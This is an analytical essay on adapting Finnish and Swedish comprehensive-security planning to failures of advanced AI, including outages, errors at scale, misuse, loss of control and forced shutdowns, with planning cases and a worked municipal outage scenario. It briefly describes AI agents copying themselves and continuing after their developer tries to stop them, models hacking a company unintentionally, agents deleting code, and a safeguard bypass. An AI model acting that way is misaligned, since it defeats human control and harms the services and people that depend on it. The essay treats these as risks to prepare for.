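# What whole-of-society preparedness for advanced AI failures would require

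## Nordic comprehensive security and its application to AI

Comprehensive security is Finland's model for keeping society running through any kind of emergency, from a failed water supply to a war. Public authorities, companies, voluntary organisations and citizens together protect the country's vital functions, which society cannot do without in any situation. The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) lists seven of these functions, including leadership, internal security and psychological resilience.

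Total defence is older and narrower than comprehensive security. It covers all the military and civilian activity that prepares a country for war. Sweden and Norway use it as their main term. *This is civil defence*, from the Government Offices of Sweden, divides total defence into military defence and civil defence, which has to keep essential goods and services flowing, protect the population and support the armed forces. In Finland, total defence is the part of comprehensive security that deals with war. Comprehensive security also covers events such as a pandemic or a breakdown in card payments, which total defence covers only if they weaken the country's ability to fight.

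### From war planning to comprehensive security

The Swedish and Finnish systems both date from the Cold War. *Rebuilding Total Defense in a Globalized Deregulated Economy* (Lallerstedt, 2021) describes Sweden's as one of the most extensive in the world. In the 1960s Sweden could mobilise around 850,000 people, and its army had its own field hospitals, bakeries and slaughterhouses. Separate national organisations handled civilian, psychological and economic defence. Finland modelled the first version of its system on Sweden's.

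The Finnish system also had its own roots, which *The Legal Foundations of Finland's Model of Comprehensive Security* (Paasonen and Widlund, 2026) traces to two 1958 laws, one on civil protection and one on emergency stockpiles. In 1959, Finnish industry set up a board to train companies to protect themselves. By 1976 the board was increasingly teaching security for normal times as well as for emergencies. The idea of "total security" grew out of its courses and later became the basis of comprehensive security. Companies were therefore part of the Finnish system almost from the start, partly on their own initiative.

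The government first set out the whole scheme in a 2003 strategy, which covered threat scenarios, each ministry's tasks and the basics of crisis management. The 2006 edition dealt mainly with managing disruptions and included a large matrix for planners. In 2010 the government gave the document its present name, widened it to new areas and services, and brought in non-governmental organisations. The term "comprehensive security" got its official definition only in December 2012, after a committee had argued for the broadest possible view of security. The 2017 edition described a form of cooperation in which everyone involved shares information and plans and trains together. The government now regards that as the point where a state-centred approach became a whole-of-society one.

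The 2025 edition followed the COVID-19 pandemic, damage to critical infrastructure, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Finland's entry into NATO. It has more on what to do once a threat is real and on the individual citizen. It also lists 56 "strategic tasks", from energy supply to religious activities, and names the ministries in charge of nearly all of them.

Comprehensive security has little legal force of its own. Paasonen and Widlund explain that the 2012 decision expressly did not make it a legal concept that could create powers. Officials drafting a law on the Government Situation Centre included the phrase in the bill but removed it after consultation. The powers and duties come from ordinary statutes such as the Emergency Powers Act and the Rescue Act. The researcher Minna Branders has criticised the concept as ambiguous, and Paasonen and Widlund think such concepts are vague partly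 by design, because vagueness leaves discretion to whoever is in government. A minister who declared AI failures a matter of comprehensive security would therefore gain no authority to order an AI system offline.

### How Sweden lost its system and began again

Finland kept its arrangements after 1991, but Swedish governments closed the civilian, psychological and economic parts of total defence once the Warsaw Pact was gone. They kept only a much smaller military, which came to buy food and other services from private suppliers.

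They kept some emergency preparedness under the idea of "societal security". *Societal Security and Total Defense* (Sundelius and Eldeblad, 2023) describes this as protecting people, society's critical functions and basic values against every kind of hazard, because many harmful consequences are similar whether the cause is malice, nature or accident. In 2009, after reforms prompted by the 2004 tsunami, which killed more than 500 Swedes, the Swedish government merged three bodies into a Civil Contingencies Agency. The agency could train, fund and coordinate others but had no authority to command them.

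Sweden resumed planning for total defence in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. The work has been slow. The armed forces and the contingencies agency (now the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency) published a common vision in 2016, parliament passed a large funding bill in 2020, and the government presented another total defence bill, for 2025 to 2030, in October 2024. The Government Offices of Sweden now count 67 agencies with special preparedness duties and ten preparedness sectors, each under a lead agency.

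Sweden's experience is useful because it shows how capacity can disappear. Many of the old laws allowing the state to commandeer people, firms and property stayed in force, but the organisations and exercises that would have made them usable were gone, so in Lallerstedt's view the laws gave a false sense of security. When COVID-19 arrived, several regions had no stocks of protective equipment, although the health authorities had recommended them, and officials had to write emergency rules for producing essential goods during the crisis. Lallerstedt advises the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which would welcome his argument that firms need compensation for preparedness costs, but the lack of stocks is harder to attribute to lobbying. He also complained that the state had started rebuilding without deciding how much resilience it wanted. Planning cases, which are agreed descriptions of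 an event against which planners measure capacity, are meant to fill that gap.

An office that hands a task to AI and stops practising the old method could lose capacity just as quietly. This is an inference from the Swedish experience, not Lallerstedt's argument.

Norway and Denmark take a similar approach, though the resemblance is weaker than outsiders tend to assume. *Nordic Societal Security* (Larsson and Rhinard, 2021) compares the four countries and finds some variant of societal security in each. Norwegian and Swedish institutions adopted the idea strongly (the Norwegian word is *samfunnssikkerhet*), and at least some Danish officials have adopted it too. In Finland the term stayed marginal because comprehensive security was already the established concept. Nordic ministers have met regularly on crisis preparedness since 2009 through the Haga initiative. Even so, "the Nordic model"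 is shorthand for a set of national systems, and the concepts most useful for AI are mainly Finnish.

### Preparing for events nobody can describe

Finnish planners separate preparedness from response. Preparedness is continuous, involves everybody and covers the full range of threats. Response starts when a particular threat becomes real, lasts a limited time and involves only the people needed. It uses capacity built beforehand, and what a future response will need determines what capacity to build. For example, a hospital that relies on an AI system to sort incoming patients by urgency prepares by writing a paper procedure and drilling its nurses in it. It responds by switching to paper when the system fails. If nobody has worked out beforehand what the hospital would need during a failure, the drills may train nurses for the wrong thing.

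They also distinguish disruptions from crises, using characteristics that the Finnish Government adapted from a European standard on crisis management. Disruptions, such as brief power cuts or temporary interruptions in payments, happen often and have limited effects. They do no long-term or significant harm to society's operating conditions, and people can usually deal with them by following a plan. Crises, such as pandemics or armed attacks, are rare and threaten the functioning or existence of society as a whole. They can arise on their own or grow out of a disruption that wasn't contained, and plans written in advance are rarely enough to resolve them.

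The government judges that threats are too varied for the country to prepare for each one separately. The 2025 strategy therefore relies on general resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected situations that comes from long preparation. This means having leaders with a reliable picture of events, people who have taken part in joint exercises, critical operations spread over several sites, and resources that can be moved where they are needed. The government compares responding to a threat with containing a forest fire, because responders may have to restrict, delay or steer the threat before eliminating it.

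There is a good argument for preparing for disruptions in general. If a hospital loses its computers, many of the immediate problems are the same whatever the cause, so planning for the loss also prepares the hospital for causes nobody foresaw. But generality can become an excuse for vagueness. If a government promises to be resilient against everything without specifying how many days a pharmacy must manage without its ordering system, nobody can check whether it has succeeded. Planners need some specific cases to decide how much resilience is enough. General resilience also offers little guidance for handling causes that behave differently from a storm, which is one reason to doubt how far the comparison with AI holds.

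### Why people apply this thinking to AI

The idea of "societal adaptation" to AI goes back to Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They observed that most work on the risks of advanced systems tries to influence which AI capabilities developers create and who gets access to them, and they expected this approach to become less effective. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Safeguards also fail, because users can prompt a model to bypass them, people with a copy of the model can remove them, and thieves can steal the model. Restrictions can also hinder legitimate uses,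 since removing virology from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore asked what society could do if it took the spread of AI as given. They split the path to damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Adaptation applies to the last three steps.

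- **Avoid** means making the harmful use harder or less attractive.
- **Defend** means accepting that the use will happen and reducing the chance or extent of the first harm.
- **Remedy** means accepting the first harm and limiting what follows from it.

The running example is a criminal who steals a company's secrets by using AI to write convincing emails to its staff. The company can avoid the attack by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them. For an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, the remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid, both of which Finnish preparedness officials would recognise.

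The two schemes divide the work differently, though. The Finnish scheme divides it by time, before and after a threat becomes real, while *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides it by where a measure acts in a chain of causes. A hospital generator is a remedy in the second scheme, but in the Finnish one, buying it is preparedness and switching it on is response. Bernardi and colleagues took their analogy from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that happens anyway. They did not claim that the measures they listed would work, and offered them as examples to help people think of more.

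More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report defines resilience as a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep functioning during it, recover, and adapt so that the next one does less harm. It describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, the report found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI setting, and the examples in its overview come from non-AI precedents.

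Lack of funding is part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute had awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but this covers several causes, of which technical solutions for AI resilience are only one. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the fact that the benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company or agency has too little reason to pay for it. This is perhaps the best argument for learning from the Nordic countries, which combine legal duties, agreements and voluntary work, and make named bodies responsible for the result, rather than waiting for resilience to pay for itself.

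### Five kinds of AI failure

Nordic doctrine divides tasks across society, distinguishes preparedness from response and disruption from crisis, and relies on general resilience, but it does not provide a plan for AI. The Finnish strategy includes technological developments among the sources of threats, but none of its 56 tasks has AI in its title, and AI is not among the fifteen threats in its illustration of the threat environment. Treating the failure of an AI system as a threat to vital functions, or asking a water utility to show that it can run without one, would extend the doctrine, as does the following classification.

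| Kind of failure | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A widely used AI system stops or becomes unreachable. | Clinics, banks and town halls lose the same service on the same morning. |
| Error at scale | The system keeps running but gives many users wrong results. | After an update, a benefits system rejects valid claims across the country. |
| Misuse | People use AI to attack. | Criminals use a model to find and exploit flaws in the software of power companies. |
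| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. | AI agents copy themselves to other servers and carry on after their developer tries to stop them. |
| Forced shutdown | A developer or authority halts AI systems deliberately, and the halt disrupts vital functions. | A government orders a widely used model offline because of a dangerous flaw. |

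Error at scale, misuse and loss of control have close counterparts in the safety literature. Bengio and colleagues define malfunction, malicious use and loss of control in their glossary, and count operational disruption among the results of a malfunction, but have no separate entry for an outage or a forced shutdown. Outages and forced shutdowns matter more to someone responsible for a hospital or a power grid than to someone studying a model, because the damage comes from the system's absence. They also fit poorly into the avoid, defend and remedy scheme, which starts from a harmful use. For an outage, the relevant step is the earlier decision to depend on the system.

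One kind of event can lead to another. An attacker may cause an outage, and a loss of control may leave a government no choice but a forced shutdown. Severity doesn't depend on the kind of event alone, since an hour-long outage is a disruption but a six-week outage could be a crisis. An outage and a forced shutdown may look the same to hospital staff, but they require different plans. During an outage, the provider works to restore service, whereas after a forced shutdown the people in charge may be working to keep the system off, perhaps for months. If the flaw also affects similar models, the hospital cannot simply switch to another supplier.

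## Choosing which AI failures to plan for

A hospital manager who knows only that AI systems might fail can't tell how many nurses to train in paper records or how many days the pharmacy should be able to order by hand. A planning case provides those numbers, and the manager may find that the pharmacy could cope for only four days of a fourteen-day failure. The case must describe an event that is plausible and hard enough to expose weak points, even if it isn't the most likely one. Everyone who would have to work together should use the same case.

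### Sweden's seven cases

Sweden's current cases are in Försvarsmakten's *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030* (2026), which the armed forces (Försvarsmakten) and the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency issued in May 2026. All seven concern war or the approach to it:

1. Hybrid threats, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and influence operations, in peacetime as well as war.
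2. Host-nation support, in which allied forces set up bases in Sweden or pass through it.
3. A limited attack on northern Sweden by airborne or special forces.
4. An attack on the island of Gotland.
5. Long-range attacks with missiles and drones.
6. Swedish forces reinforcing NATO's northern flank in Finland.
7. Swedish forces reinforcing NATO in the Baltic region.

A real conflict would mix these seven cases, so total defence has to cope with all of them at once, even at short notice. Each organisation also has to adapt the cases to its own work and location, so a port on Gotland and a payments company in Stockholm should have different plans.

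Sweden must be able to handle at least three months of a war in Europe that seriously affects how society functions. Within that period, anyone who runs a vital function must keep it going for at least two weeks, largely on their own resources. The two weeks cover the first phase of an attack, when help may not come, and give the rest of society time to switch to wartime production and transport. Försvarsmakten explains this purpose but gives no calculation to support the figure of two weeks.

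The most useful part for an AI planner is a long list of effects, arranged by function, with those that could occur in peacetime marked. For example, benefit payments may be late, and a delay of several weeks soon hurts people with little money. Authorities may lose access to personal and address data. Attacks on medical records may force care staff back to manual routines, and in war electronic payments may fail nationwide for days, weeks or months. An AI failure could produce several of these effects, although none of the seven cases is about AI. The list is deliberately general so that the government can publish it, and each sector has to work out the details.

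Swedish planners also include some events they think unlikely, such as chemical or nuclear attacks, because the consequences would be so serious. This is a useful precedent for AI, because some of the worst possible failures have never happened.

### What an AI case has to specify

An AI failure scenario needs to be described in more detail than a missile strike on a power station, because most people have a fair idea of what the missile would do but much less idea of what happens when an AI system fails.

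| The case specifies | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Warning time | Whether staff can print lists, call in colleagues or postpone other work before the failure begins. |
| Duration | How many shifts of manual work the organisation needs, and how large a backlog builds up. |
| Spread | Whether neighbours and other suppliers can help, or have the same problem. |
| Absent or wrong | Whether staff notice at once, or act on bad results for weeks. |
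| Adapting adversary | Whether a fallback that works on Monday becomes Tuesday's target. |
| Recovery | Whether the old service can return, and which harms nobody can undo. |

The plan may depend most on whether the AI system stops working or produces wrong results. If a benefits system goes down, the office needs people who can decide claims by hand. If the system is rejecting valid claims, the office needs several things that a plan written for an outage doesn't provide. It first needs a way to notice the errors, such as having a person check a daily sample. Then it needs someone with the authority to switch off a system that appears to be working, and a record of which decisions to reopen.

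### Finding cases in a system's controls

Planners who simply list what might go wrong tend to list failures they have already heard about. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use a more methodical approach called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes it for the most advanced AI systems, because their developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. People, teams and programs give one another instructions, and a missing or unsuitable instruction can lead to harm even if every component works as its designers intended.

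The method has four stages. Suppose a municipality uses an AI system to schedule visits to elderly people who receive care at home.

First, the analyst lists the losses nobody is prepared to accept and the hazards behind them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the loss is serious harm to a client, and one hazard is that a client who needs insulin isn't on any carer's list. If that client lives alone and nobody telephones, the hazard leads to the loss. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint, in this case that every client who needs insulin must be on a carer's list. Any fallback has to satisfy the same constraint.

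Second, the analyst maps who controls what. The AI system assigns visits, a manager approves the list and carers report back. The provider can update or halt the model, and a government may be able to order a halt.

Third, the analyst asks four questions about each of these control actions. What if it doesn't happen? What if it happens but is itself harmful? What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? For the scheduling system, the answers might be that no list arrives, that clients are missing from the list, that the list arrives after the shift has started, or that carers keep using an old list after a client's needs have changed.

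Fourth, the analyst works out what could cause each of these. The list might fail to arrive because of a technical fault, an unpaid bill or a government order. Clients might be missing from it because of a faulty update or because an attacker has changed the records.

The missing list is an outage, and the list with missing clients is an error at scale. The analyst can ask the same questions about the provider's power to halt the model. The provider might fail to halt a dangerous model, halt a harmless one, halt a dangerous one too late, or keep it off long after fixing the problem. The analyst can therefore start with one municipality's care schedule and also identify the risks of loss of control and forced shutdown.

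There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to the pilot's account, an analysis done at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a hindsight judgement from one company, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. STPA identifies far more unsafe actions than anyone could plan for, and it doesn't show how likely each one is or how long it would last. The planner still has to group those that would look the same to staff and choose the durations.

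### Why failures spread

An analysis of one municipality can miss what happens when two hundred depend on the same supplier. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technical systems are bound to have accidents because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity lets failures combine in ways their designers could not foresee, and tight coupling leaves so little slack in time or capacity that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

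Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the idea of normal accidents to AI. He thinks countries should expect "normal AI accidents" because companies are putting fast-acting AI agents into systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. He describes plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe. He argues by analogy and does not estimate how often such incidents would happen, but his argument is a reason to plan for mid-sized failures as well as the extremes.

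Four recent events show how coupling works, although none was an AI failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike counted about 97 percent of the affected systems as back online on 25 July.

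In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business came into conflict and erased the address record of a database service in Virginia. Engineers fixed that in about three hours, but other Amazon services relied on the database, and the whole disruption lasted about 15 hours. A planner who asks a supplier only how quickly it can fix a fault will therefore underestimate how long the disruption can last.

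The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread even faster. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. Spain lost 15 gigawatts in about five seconds, some 60 percent of the electricity it was using. Yet the grid operator had restored the transmission network by about four the next morning. It could do this so quickly because some power stations could restart without outside electricity, and because France and Morocco still had power to send.

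In August 2025, attackers hit Miljödata, whose software Swedish municipalities use to handle sick leave and workplace injuries. The attack affected around 200 of the country's 290 municipalities, and the attackers later published personal data on more than a million people. Restoring the software cannot make published medical details private again. The attack also shows that a scenario in which most Swedish municipalities depend on a single, little-known supplier is realistic.

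These events are good precedents for the sudden loss of a shared digital service but poor ones for a service that gives wrong results, because people could soon see that something was broken in each case. They are also limited precedents for a general outage lasting 14 days, since most users had their service back within a day or a week.

### Which AI failures have happened

A forced shutdown provides a longer precedent. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of getting round one model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed but complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains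 that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

The nationality check hardly matters to a Swedish planner, because nearly every user in Sweden would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to perform one. The event was not a full test, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology firms rather than a breakdown in public services. Still, customers had no warning and did not know how long the suspension would last.

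Misuse has precedents too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, according to *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (Martin, 2026). The headline forecast in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) is that AI-powered attacks will reach the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The rise in attacks and the NCSC's forecast support a planning scenario in which such an attack disrupts a vital function for weeks.

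The closest precedent for error at scale is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which did not involve AI. From 2015 to 2019, it used a crude automated calculation to demand repayments from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials kept using it for years despite complaints. Jackson lists many recent errors by AI systems, including agents that deleted companies' code and false accusations against people, but these were mostly local. Large automated errors and failures that spread through a shared supplier have happened separately. One faulty model misleading many authorities at the same time would combine the two.

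The case for planning for a loss of control rests mainly on argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The incident shows that models can attack a real company without anyone intending it, but it falls well short of a loss of control. Sweden's treatment of nuclear attack suggests including loss of control in plans anyway, as long as planners state that they chose it for its consequences.

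#### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies informed the US government first and are withholding their methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Those attacks did not affect systems in use, but the new findings concern algorithms that are in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption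 threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery new and valid.

Nothing has stopped working, and nobody has reported an attack. Harm would begin, and could spread very widely, if someone hostile made the same discovery. Nobody knows how much warning time that leaves. The system would still appear to work, because encrypted messages would arrive as usual while an outsider read them. Recovery means moving to the new standards, but that cannot protect messages an adversary has already copied.

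Planners also have to choose between deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported moving as soon as possible. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. He told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that it would remain a matter of national security. That should reassure people with bank accounts much more than total defence planners, whose likely adversary is a state.

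A sensible planning case would assume that a hostile state can read or forge traffic protected by the old standards from a fixed date, perhaps the middle of 2027. Each authority could then list which of its systems would still be exposed on that date. It could do this without knowing which algorithms are weak, which neither the companies nor the governments have disclosed.

### A worked case: fourteen days without the provider

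This case and all its figures are invented. At 6:40 on a Monday morning in November, an AI provider that 190 of Sweden's 290 municipalities use stops responding. Its website is down and nobody answers the telephone. The service returns exactly two weeks later. Until then, the municipalities receive no reliable explanation, so they cannot tell whether the cause is bankruptcy, a foreign government's order or an attack. They lose access to the models but do not receive faulty output from them, and in the basic version no adversary exploits the confusion.

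Some municipalities outside the 190 contracts also lose services, because a payroll company and a firm that runs municipal switchboards have built their products on the same models. Swedish war planning assumes that less affected areas will help those that are worse hit, but here most of a municipality's neighbours have the same problem and are calling the same few alternative suppliers and consultants.

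A municipality might use an AI system to schedule 1,800 daily visits to 600 home-care clients. If the system fails on Monday morning, little goes wrong that day because the carers already have their lists, but by Tuesday they need new ones. With a copy of Monday's list saved outside the system, coordinators only have to enter the changes. If 5 percent of visits change each day, that would be 90 changes, and three coordinators who can each handle 30 could keep the service going. Without a saved list, they would have to rebuild all 1,800 visits from individual care decisions and find the insulin visits among them.

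The social assistance office's problem develops more slowly. The office receives 60 applications each working day. Each of its six officers can decide ten a day with the AI system's help, which is just enough to keep up, but only four by hand.

- By hand, the office decides 24 applications a day and falls behind by 36.
- After ten working days, 360 applications are waiting.
- When the service returns, overtime raises the office's capacity to 66 a day, so the backlog shrinks by six a day.
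- The office needs 60 working days, or 12 weeks, to clear it.

The two-week outage has become a 14-week disruption for people applying for money to live on. If the municipality had four more employees who could each decide four applications a day by hand, the backlog would reach only 200, and the office would clear it in about seven weeks. Spare capacity after the service returns matters as much as capacity during the outage, and planners can easily overlook it if their plan ends on day 14. A real planner would have to measure these rates, preferably by asking officers to work without the system for a day.

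The plan should set a deadline for when departments stop waiting for the service to return. Nobody knows on Monday that the outage will last two weeks, so people will be tempted to keep waiting another hour, especially if the provider has recovered quickly before. One rule would be that if the service isn't back by noon, every department changes to manual work and stays with it for at least three days, even if the service briefly returns.

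There are two fair objections to the case. A large provider is unlikely to vanish completely, because it has several data centres and strong commercial reasons to restore service. The 14-day figure is also somewhat arbitrary, and its main advantage is that it matches the two weeks for which Swedish organisations must already manage on their own. The June 2026 suspension partly answers both objections. It lasted longer than 14 days, and its cause was a legal order, which extra data centres do not protect against. But it removed two models rather than a whole company, so the complete disappearance of a provider is still supported only by argument.

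### Few cases or effects whatever the cause

The municipality's plan for those two weeks would hardly change if the cause were a cut cable, which again supports general resilience. Planning by effect also sets a measurable requirement that the care office manage for 14 days without its scheduling system, whatever the cause. Staff rarely know the cause on the first morning anyway. Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because people prepare for the one they were given and are then surprised by a different one. A short list of cases will always leave something out, as the cryptography disclosure shows.

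Planning only by effect also has a weakness, because "loss of service" describes only one way AI systems fail. An office that can manage 14 days without its AI system may still send out wrong decisions for months while using it. An adversary may attack the fallback. A forced shutdown may also rule out switching to a similar model, the obvious remedy for an ordinary outage. The slow loss of skills has no clear starting point and fits neither approach well.

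Sweden uses both methods. Its seven cases lead to a list of effects by function, and each organisation plans from the cases and the list together. The same approach could work for AI with fairly few cases. For every vital function that depends on an AI system, planners could start by assuming that the system is unavailable for 14 days, whatever the reason. They would then add a separate case only where the cause changes what people should do. Wrong results, an adapting attacker, a shutdown that has to stay in force and a loss of control would each need a separate case. A cut cable would not, and nor would a bankruptcy unless it ended the service permanently.

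## Ranking the societal functions to protect first

No municipality can write and practise a manual routine for every AI system in a single year, so planners need to rank them. Finland and Sweden publish lists of the functions that society has to keep going. These lists are a good starting point, but neither shows which AI dependency to deal with first. To decide that, planners need to compare how soon people would come to harm after a failure with how soon a fallback could start.

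### Finland's seven functions and 56 tasks

The Finnish Government divides its seven vital functions into strategic tasks, very unevenly.

| Vital function | Tasks | A task that an AI failure could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 3 | Keeping the state leadership informed of events |
| International and EU activities | 5 | Keeping foreign trade working |
| Defence capability | 2 | Coordinating total defence |
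| Internal security | 16 | Running the emergency response centres |
| Economy, infrastructure and security of supply | 20 | Safeguarding the energy supply |
| Functional capacity of the population and services | 3 | Securing people's income through social security |
| Psychological resilience | 7 | Communicating with the public |

"Functional capacity" means people's ability to cope with daily life, which health care, social security and education support. The number of tasks within a function doesn't indicate its importance, since all of military defence counts as one task. The functions also have no order of priority. The Security Committee's *Vital functions of Society* presents them as a diamond to show how strongly they depend on each other.

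When several ministries share a task, the Finnish Government makes the first one listed responsible for coordinating and reporting on it. The state leadership receives a security report every year. The tasks add no new duties, so they mainly clarify who is accountable when something has been neglected.

For each task, those responsible have to consider at least operating methods, organisation, training, material, leadership, staff, infrastructure and information. The same list is an adequate checklist for assessing a dependency on AI. For example, if a water utility lets an AI system schedule its pumps, it may have written instructions for running them by hand and enough staff on shift to do it. But if nobody has practised since the system was installed, and the normal reservoir levels are stored only inside it, the utility lacks training and information, and the fallback may not work.

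Most of the services in which AI matters most belong to the economy and infrastructure function. Health care is split between two functions, with its information systems and critical supplies a task under infrastructure and access to care a task under functional capacity. A failed medicine-ordering system would affect both tasks, and officials who report on them separately could miss that both problems came from the same AI supplier.

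### Sweden's longer list

In its action plan for resilience, the Swedish government (Regeringen) tells the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (MCF) to list vital societal functions. Other organisations can choose whether to use the list. MCF (2026) defines these as functions necessary for society's basic needs, values or security. Swedish planners then identify the "essential activities" that keep each function going. For the function of drinking water, for example, a particular waterworks is an essential activity.

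Slides from Fagersta kommun (2023), a Swedish municipality, show how officials worked with an earlier version of the list. It had separate entries for childcare, foreign trade, adult education, and news and public information, all of which Finland places inside broader functions. Officials were to use the list to identify matching activities in their own organisation and area. Although the list is voluntary, the results would feed into many other plans, including those for emergency water, pandemics and procurement, and into Styrel, the Swedish scheme for deciding which users keep their electricity in a shortage.

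The agency later sent out a new draft for comment. *Remissvar av MSB:s vägledning Lista på viktiga samhällsfunktioner*, a reply from the defence and technology trade associations SOFF and Teknikföretagen, describes part of it. In the draft, military defence had a special status, and industry, construction and trade appeared as a future preparedness sector. The number of sectors has been growing. The official emergency website Krisinformation.se lists twelve, two more than in the Government Offices' description of civil defence.

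Sweden also has a binding list, which is easy to confuse with the voluntary one. MCF's *Myndigheten för civilt försvars föreskrifter om samhällsviktiga verksamheter vid utländska direktinvesteringar* (2026) lists essential activities across fifteen chapters, but it does so to determine which companies the state screens when foreign investors want to buy into them. A company can matter for investment screening without being urgent at the start of an AI failure.

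Neither Swedish list settles what to protect first. Försvarsdepartementet's *Nationell strategi för motståndskraft i samhällsviktig verksamhet 2026–2030*, the defence ministry's resilience strategy, names five things worth protecting:

- life and health
- the functioning of society
- democracy, the rule of law and human rights
- national sovereignty
- the environment and economic assets

The five are equal in principle. But the ministry acknowledges that officials may have to weigh them against each other depending on the event, which leaves the hardest part of the ranking to whoever is on duty.

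The Finnish approach is better for identifying the ministry responsible for a function, and the Swedish approach is better for identifying the particular operation that keeps the function going. Someone planning for AI failures needs to know both, such as who is responsible for the supply of medicines and which ordering system a given hospital uses.

### Where AI matters most

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes AI as becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. The utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and his co-authors also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse a decision. They want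 safeguards now because they think changing course will soon be very expensive.

The study covers the United States, so a Nordic planner would have to check each dependency in their own country. The table below extends the question to eight functions. The uses listed are common, and the third column is inferred from how the services work rather than drawn from records of past failures.

| Function | Common uses of AI | What would probably fail first | What depends on it |
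|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasting demand and wind power, finding faults | Forecasts, so operators need more reserve power | Almost everything, including data centres |
| Communications | Finding faults, filtering out attacks | Speed of repair and defence | Payments, emergency calls, access to AI services |
| Payments | Screening for fraud | Valid payments, if the screening rejects them | Shops, pharmacies, fuel stations |
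| Health care | Reading scans, writing notes, forecasting supplies | Speed of diagnosis and restocking | Patients, and employers whose staff are ill |
| Food logistics | Forecasting sales, ordering stock | Fresh food, which shops reorder most often | Households, hospital and school kitchens |
| Water | Finding leaks, scheduling pumps | Pump timing and early warning of faults | Hospitals, food factories, firefighters |
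| Public administration | Sorting applications, drafting decisions | Processing times | Benefit claimants, other authorities |
| Leadership's picture of events | Summarising and translating reports | Speed, or accuracy if the summaries are wrong | Every decision about priorities |

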